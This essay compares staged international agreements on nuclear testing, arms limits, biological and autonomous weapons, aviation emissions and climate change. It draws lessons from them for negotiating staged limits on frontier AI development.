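Chemical weapons differ from frontier AI mainly in how little governments gave up by banning them. By the 1990s, most armed forces considered gas unreliable, and nuclear powers had little need for it. Few governments see frontier AI as similarly dispensable. The underlying competition also continued for 68 years after the 1925 ban, far longer than any AI roadmap can allow for its early stages.

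### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. Each had announced its own pause, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union began a large series of tests in September 1961, and the United States resumed two weeks later.

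A nuclear test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started before their government ended the testing pause. AI companies could likewise use a voluntary pause to collect data and chips for a training run that would begin the day the pause ended. Amodei's compulsory waits between models would also allow this, although everyone covered by the law would have the same opportunity.

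Negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban failed mainly over underground tests, which scientists could not always distinguish from earthquakes with the instruments of the time. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out instead of waiting for better verification, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect with equipment it already had.

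The 1963 treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. With most of the fallout gone, governments faced less pressure to ban all tests, and they did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996. The treaty gives critics of gradual plans a strong example of a partial agreement taking the place of a full one.

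The one intermediate step came in 1974, when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk post *The return of nuclear testing?*. Estimates of an explosion's size from distant vibrations depend on the local rock, so a permitted test near the limit could look like a violation. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. A compute threshold could face the same problem if the parties agreed on a number before they agreed on how to measure compute.

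The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), whose text is reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans all nuclear explosions, with no minimum size. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and could not reach it. Supporters therefore took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996.

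The vote bypassed the holdouts in Geneva, but they can still block entry into force because the treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear technology at the time. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 signatures but only 35 of the 44 necessary ratifications. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that a 179th country ratified recently, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all nine of these countries ratify.

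Even so, a preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected all six of North Korea's tests. Only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998. An unratified treaty and a set of voluntary moratoriums have therefore lasted ten times as long as the pause of 1958. One likely reason is that the older nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from hundreds of tests and could simulate explosions on computers, so they gave up much less by stopping than they had in 1958. AI developers still expect to gain a lot from the next training run, so the 1958 pause is the closer comparison.

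The restraint on nuclear testing may not last. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. Inspectors could visit the suspected sites only if the test ban treaty were in force.

Inspectors were working in member countries within about four years of the Chemical Weapons Convention opening for signature, because ratification by any 65 countries was enough to bring it into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs 44 specific countries to ratify it and has still not entered into force. An AI treaty that had to wait for every country with frontier developers would risk the same outcome.

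### Aviation emissions

Aviation is the only case in which governments set the date of the binding stage at the outset. In October 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). It has two voluntary phases, from 2021 to 2023 and from 2024 to 2026. It becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027 for every state that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, and for any others needed to cover 90% of that traffic. ICAO's *Resolution A42-22* exempts the least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries unless they volunteer.

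The European Union did much to bring about a global charge on airline emissions. In 2008 it decided to make all airlines flying to or from Europe pay for their emissions under its own trading system. The United States, China, Japan and others protested, and the EU suspended the plan for long-distance flights to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure (Barata, Ramirez Ballagas et al., 2026, *CORSIA at a crossroads*). Governments that had resisted any charge accepted a mild global one when the alternative was the stricter European scheme.

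CORSIA does not cap emissions. Airlines pay for growth above a baseline by buying credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided or removed somewhere else, or they can reduce the bill by using approved fuels. Until 2032, the share of its emissions that an airline must offset depends only on the growth of the whole industry:

(covered emissions this year − 85% of covered emissions in 2019) ÷ covered emissions this year

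If the total were 10% above its 2019 level, the share would be (1.10 − 0.85)/1.10, or about 23%. An airline that emitted a million tonnes would need about 227,000 credits, even if its own emissions had not grown. From 2033, 15% of the calculation will depend on the airline's own growth.

ICAO originally planned to require airlines to offset emissions above the average of 2019 and 2020. International aviation emissions fell by more than half in 2020 because of the pandemic, so that baseline would have been below 75% of the 2019 level. Governments instead used the full 2019 level for the pilot phase, which produced no obligations. The baseline ICAO adopted in 2022, 85% of the 2019 level, was stricter than the pilot's but looser than the original plan, although Climate Focus (2026) describes it as tighter than the original design.

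The number of participating states has grown every year, from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026. It will reach 134 in 2027, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026). Estimates of the share of international aviation emissions covered vary. An industry campaign cited by Euronews (2026) puts the current share at about 60%, and the European Commission at less than 70%. The airlines' trade association expects about 85% from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026), but that presumably assumes that the large countries due to join will apply the rules.

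China may not take part in CORSIA's 2027 phase. It supported the scheme at first but turned against it in 2019, when it joined Russia in arguing that the scheme penalised developing countries, Reuters reported. In a commentary on China's aviation policy, Ma writes that the 2027 phase "should not be interpreted as binding" on when China takes part, and suggests that Beijing could stay technically prepared without joining. India, by contrast, held a ministerial meeting in July 2026 to prepare for compliance in 2027, according to ANI's *India Reviews Sustainable Aviation Fuel Readiness for CORSIA* (2026).

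A government can resist a "mandatory" date because ICAO cannot fine airlines. Its resolution leaves enforcement to national law, and the treaty that founded the agency allows a state to depart from a standard by giving notice. The United States takes part in the voluntary phases, but Transport & Environment, a campaign group, says that neither it nor China has put the scheme into national law. Carbon Market Watch (2026), another campaign group, calculates that American airlines would owe $126.9 million for 2024 and doubts that anyone will make them pay. The US government has said it will wait for other large markets such as China and India.

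The uncertainty has led airlines to wait too. They need 100 to 150 million credits for 2024 to 2026 and have until 31 January 2028 to use them. By July 2026 the approved programmes had issued only about 41 million, according to Barata and colleagues. A Bloomberg columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) explains that airlines see little reason to buy while an American withdrawal or a European change of policy could reduce demand or bring down the scheme.

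The EU revived its threat in July 2026, when the European Commission concluded that CORSIA was too weak and proposed that, from 2029, European charges also cover departing flights of up to about 5,000 kilometres. GreenAir News reports that flights to the United States, China, India and Brazil would not be covered. Airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA, and the Commission would review the arrangement in 2032. ICAO objects that the proposal would undermine the global scheme, which might not exist without the first European threat.

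An AI agreement could copy the fixed date, so that governments don't have to decide again whether to begin the next stage. The threat of stricter rules in a large market might also work for AI, since the EU can already fine developers of general-purpose models. But CORSIA's way of protecting volunteers from unfair competition would be hard to copy. CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, so all airlines on that route face the same rule. AI has no equivalent of routes, so a company can train a model in a country outside the agreement and compete with companies in member countries almost everywhere.

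CORSIA's governments also review it every three years, and they had more than ten years to prepare for its mandatory phase. The date for that phase is certain, but it is unclear whether China will participate or the United States will enforce it.

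## Earlier staged regimes that stalled or came apart

The binding stage for airlines has not yet begun. Governments reached a binding stage in the main climate treaties in 1997, then retreated to targets that each country sets for itself. Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow went much further, with deep cuts and inspections, but the last of them expired in February 2026. Efforts to inspect for biological weapons and to regulate autonomous weapons stalled at a much earlier stage.

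### From binding climate targets back to pledges

The climate convention of 1992 gave industrial countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995, when many looked likely to miss it, the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for industrial countries only, because those countries had caused most of the problem.

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Five months later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required only industrial countries to cut their emissions, to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

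Kyoto's entry-into-force clause then gave Russia a veto. The industrial countries that ratified had to account for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so the other countries could reach only 47%. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the following February, more than seven years after its adoption.

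All 36 countries that fully took part in the first round of the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, although nine of them needed credits from abroad. Even so, global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Much of the growth came from countries without targets, including China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Canada withdrew, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for a second round, which covered only about 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment containing the second-round targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

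After governments failed to agree on a broader binding climate treaty in Copenhagen in 2009, they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Each country chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years. More than 190 parties have joined. President Obama could join without asking the Senate, partly because the targets were not binding, but joining this way also made it easy for a later president to leave. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, when President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention.

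The promised emissions cuts are still far too small. Emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Carbon Brief reports that current pledges would reduce this by 11 to 15% by 2035 if every country kept them. Returning warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after a temporary overshoot, would take a 45% cut. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints a UN summary, reports that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

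Defenders of the Paris Agreement answer that it gained the breadth Kyoto lacked. Emissions have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, about half the earlier rate. By 2025, projected warming under current policies had fallen by about 1°C since 2015, and net-zero pledges covered about 70% of global emissions, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*.

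It is hard to tell how much of this improvement Paris caused. Solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and many governments might have supported them without a treaty. The UN summary finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and the pledges to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), so what countries have promised beyond their existing policies would avert only 0.2°C. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the American withdrawal and accompanying policy changes added about 0.1°C to projected warming.

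The latest climate conference, in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, ran two days late and failed to adopt its main text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). People disagree about whom to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, point out that many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its flaws. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead starts its account with the small group of countries that kept fossil fuels out of the text.

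Either side could block a decision because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. Since the 1990s they have worked under draft rules of procedure and decided by consensus. At Antalya they also discussed how they make decisions, failed to agree, and put the subject on the next conference's agenda.

The order of the steps explains only part of this history, since the ozone regime followed the same order and worked. An important difference is that the ozone regime gave developing countries later deadlines, whereas Kyoto gave them no targets and set no date or condition for adding any. A staged AI treaty that bound only today's leading developers could fail in the same way unless it stated in advance when its limits would apply to others.

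### Copying Paris for AI

Some writers think the Paris Agreement would be a good model for AI. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that letting countries choose their own targets probably brought in many that would have refused Kyoto's. A broad AI agreement could likewise show that rival powers can still cooperate. The article acknowledges that governments can promise very little, and that those that have missed their own targets may hesitate to criticise others. It adds that the United States and China are probably less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate, which is discouraging given the American record on climate.

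In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes keeping the Paris Agreement's regular updates and wide membership but adding checks borrowed from nuclear arms control. She calls for common definitions for frontier models, compulsory incident reports, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on countries that ignore their commitments.

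The two halves of this proposal conflict, since almost every country joined the Paris Agreement partly because it has no penalty for missing a target.

A more modest combination might work, in which each country sets its own compute threshold and lets inspectors check that its companies stay below it. A government might find it easier to accept inspection of a limit it had set itself, and the inspectors would gain experience for a later treaty. But the arrangement would not reduce the danger much by itself. If China set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and the United States set its own at 10²⁸, American companies could still train the models the agreement was meant to prevent.

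### American and Russian nuclear limits

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited the weapons their satellites could count. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers and a treaty limiting missile defences. Later treaties also limited warheads and provided for inspectors to check them.

| Agreement | Main limit on each side | Means of checking | How it ended |
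|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites | Ran out in 1977, though both sides kept to it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites, later one | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | Satellites | Never ratified; United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
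| Intermediate-range treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, by agreed counting rules | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | No land-based missiles with several warheads | Inspections | Never in force; Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

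The first step, the 1972 freeze, covered launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both countries therefore fitted their missiles with several warheads, and their warhead totals multiplied. A compute threshold could have a similar side effect if it encouraged companies to put more effort into efficient algorithms.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, went on to cut their combined arsenals from more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 8,000 in military stockpiles by 2025. Treaties were not the only reason, since Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without one. But the treaties also allowed inspectors from each country to visit the other's nuclear bases regularly for more than three decades, which few people would have predicted in 1972.

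The system broke down gradually. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences because it wanted protection against countries such as North Korea, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the intermediate-range treaty prohibited, and Russia denied it. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on intelligence that the United States was reluctant to publish. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

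New START lasted 15 years. The pandemic stopped its inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. To keep binding limits after February 2026, they would have needed to negotiate a new agreement during the war in Ukraine.

President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two sides reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). After the six months, Kommersant reported that Washington had shown no interest in the offer and wanted a "better" deal that included China, and its source said no dialogue was under way. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have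 begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Trump also said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. On nuclear weapons, the three powers have returned to the kind of declaration that many roadmaps start with.

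The two countries went from a crude freeze to detailed, well-verified cuts, much as supporters of gradual plans recommend. Apart from the problem with multiple warheads, the order of these steps did not cause the failure. The cuts did not last because they depended on the continued support of both governments. The end dates in the START treaties forced a decision at a bad moment, but treaties without end dates did no better, since the United States withdrew from both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

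The record is less discouraging for plans that need to last only a limited time. *Plan A* requires its deal to last 11 years, and New START lasted 15. A halt of several decades would have to outlast most of the treaties in the table and cope with countries that become important after it begins. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear arms in 1972, but half a century later China had become too important to leave out of arms control and saw no reason to join.

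### A biological weapons ban without inspections

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Many governments thought these weapons were of little military use, so a complete ban seemed possible. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, however, so the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not include them. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

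The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but it went on to secretly build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

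Members tried to add the missing checks in stages. In 1986 they agreed to exchange declarations, later made annually, about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. The declarations were not legally binding, and for decades fewer than half the members sent one in most years. In 1995 a negotiating group started work on a protocol with compulsory declarations, laboratory visits and short-notice investigations.

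The United States rejected the roughly 200-page draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme but expose commercial secrets and defensive research. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. They never resumed negotiations on the draft, although in 2022 they set up a new working group that could consider verification again.

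The American objection had some merit. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe with equipment that also makes vaccines, and its staff can destroy the evidence quickly, so no protocol could have made inspections as reliable as counting missile silos. Inspectors would face the same problem if better algorithms eventually let someone train a dangerous AI model on a few dozen chips.

The order of steps did more damage in the case of the Biological Weapons Convention than in any of the others. It banned the weapons completely but without inspections, and once governments had the ban, they no longer needed to accept inspections to get it. Chemical weapons negotiators worked on a ban and inspections together and got both, though it took them 21 years longer. In 1972, however, the alternative to a biological weapons ban without inspections may have been no ban at all. The 1972 treaty also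 made the weapons so illegitimate that no government now admits to having them. An AI treaty would benefit less from such a stigma, because companies and governments are proud of their frontier models.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty whose protocols restrict specific weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The next step would be a sixth protocol, but the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

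A binding text on autonomous weapons looked possible in the autumn of 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian ambassador's plan for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. That same month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. By the middle of the review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026).

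The United States preferred voluntary norms on AI weapons, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way on the last night to keep both countries on board. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about 2 a.m., governments were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both wordings, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

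An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, thinks this shows progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Ticinonews' *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). All the main military powers are among the convention's 128 parties, and they have at least agreed to draft a text. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

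Leaving the legal form until last may make the drafting harder. Governments often accept strict wording because they know the text will not bind them. When the form is undecided, a cautious government has reason to resist every strict sentence in case it becomes law. The majority could still end up with a weak text that binds nobody.

Most governments were ready to move from principles to a treaty, but the consensus rule let a few block one. The gradual order itself did little harm. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did so successfully in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 five European countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never accepted its limits.

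### Hard questions left for later

Negotiations on plastic pollution stalled because governments had put off their most difficult disagreement. In March 2022 they agreed to write a binding treaty by the end of 2024. The mandate covered the "full life cycle" of plastics, which some countries took to include limits on production, while oil-producing countries took it to mean mainly waste. The negotiators missed their deadline and failed again in August 2025, still divided on production. They had also left open whether they could vote if they failed to reach consensus.

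The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. They had not settled how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses would get a share of the resulting vaccines, so they left this to an annex and gave themselves another year to write it. They also decided that no country could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex. This protected developing countries from giving up samples before they knew what they would receive, but it also let the disagreement delay the rest of the agreement.

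AI negotiators could similarly postpone the question of who stays ahead. They might never return to it if the rest of the treaty takes effect first, as happened with biological inspections. But if the whole treaty has to wait for an answer, as in the pandemic agreement, it may stall.

### Why the same causes did not always lead to failure

It would be easy to conclude from these cases that consensus rules, missing powers, postponed verification and changes of government ruin staged agreements. But the same things happened in regimes that worked:

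| Feature | Where it did harm | Where a regime succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by consensus | Climate, autonomous weapons | Ozone, chemical weapons |
| A major power outside | Kyoto without the United States, nuclear limits without China | Ozone before China and India joined |
| Verification left for later | Biological weapons | American and Soviet nuclear limits |
| A change of government or policy | Kyoto, Paris, missile defence | Chemical weapons |

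A consensus requirement probably does the most harm when negotiators can't fall back on a vote. The ozone treaty allows such a vote, which gives a country that expects to lose more reason to compromise. Climate negotiators have no such rule. Neither did the chemical weapons negotiators, but by 1992 none of the governments that mattered wanted to block them. In 1996, India blocked the nuclear test ban in the same forum under the same consensus rule.

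How much it matters when a major power stays out of an agreement depends on what that country can do from outside. Kyoto's members had no means of pressuring the United States comparable to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips would have more leverage over a country that stayed out, unless that country was the United States.

Postponing verification did little harm in the nuclear case because states could already check the first limits by satellite. The biological ban covered everything from the first day, and states had no comparable way to check it. An AI plan could therefore reasonably start without inspectors if it first limited something visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. A ban on certain kinds of research would be harder to check from outside, as the biological ban was.

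Changes of government are the hardest to plan for, and they can help as well as harm. The inspections of the late 1980s became possible when Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The United States abandoned Kyoto after George W. Bush took office, although the Senate had made ratification unlikely long before. A treaty can make withdrawal slower or harder, but it cannot stop a determined government from leaving.

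Hindsight also makes the causes look clearer than they were at the time. Whether a regime counts as a success depends on when it is judged. In 1985, 60 years after the ban on using chemical weapons, people could fairly have called chemical disarmament a failure. In 2012, with New START in force and inspectors at work, the nuclear treaties were perhaps the best example of stages leading to lasting limits. The expert group on autonomous weapons could still produce a binding protocol in 2028, though that looks unlikely now.

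These cases are also famous, and people tend to remember treaties that succeeded or failed dramatically. Talks that officials never started, or quietly abandoned like many of the trade negotiations Konken traced, leave less of a record. A few cases that differ in so many ways are not enough to establish how often staged plans fail or to separate one cause from another. New START, for example, expired during a war, while China was expanding its arsenal and after the treaty's only permitted extension, and there is no way to test how much each of these contributed.
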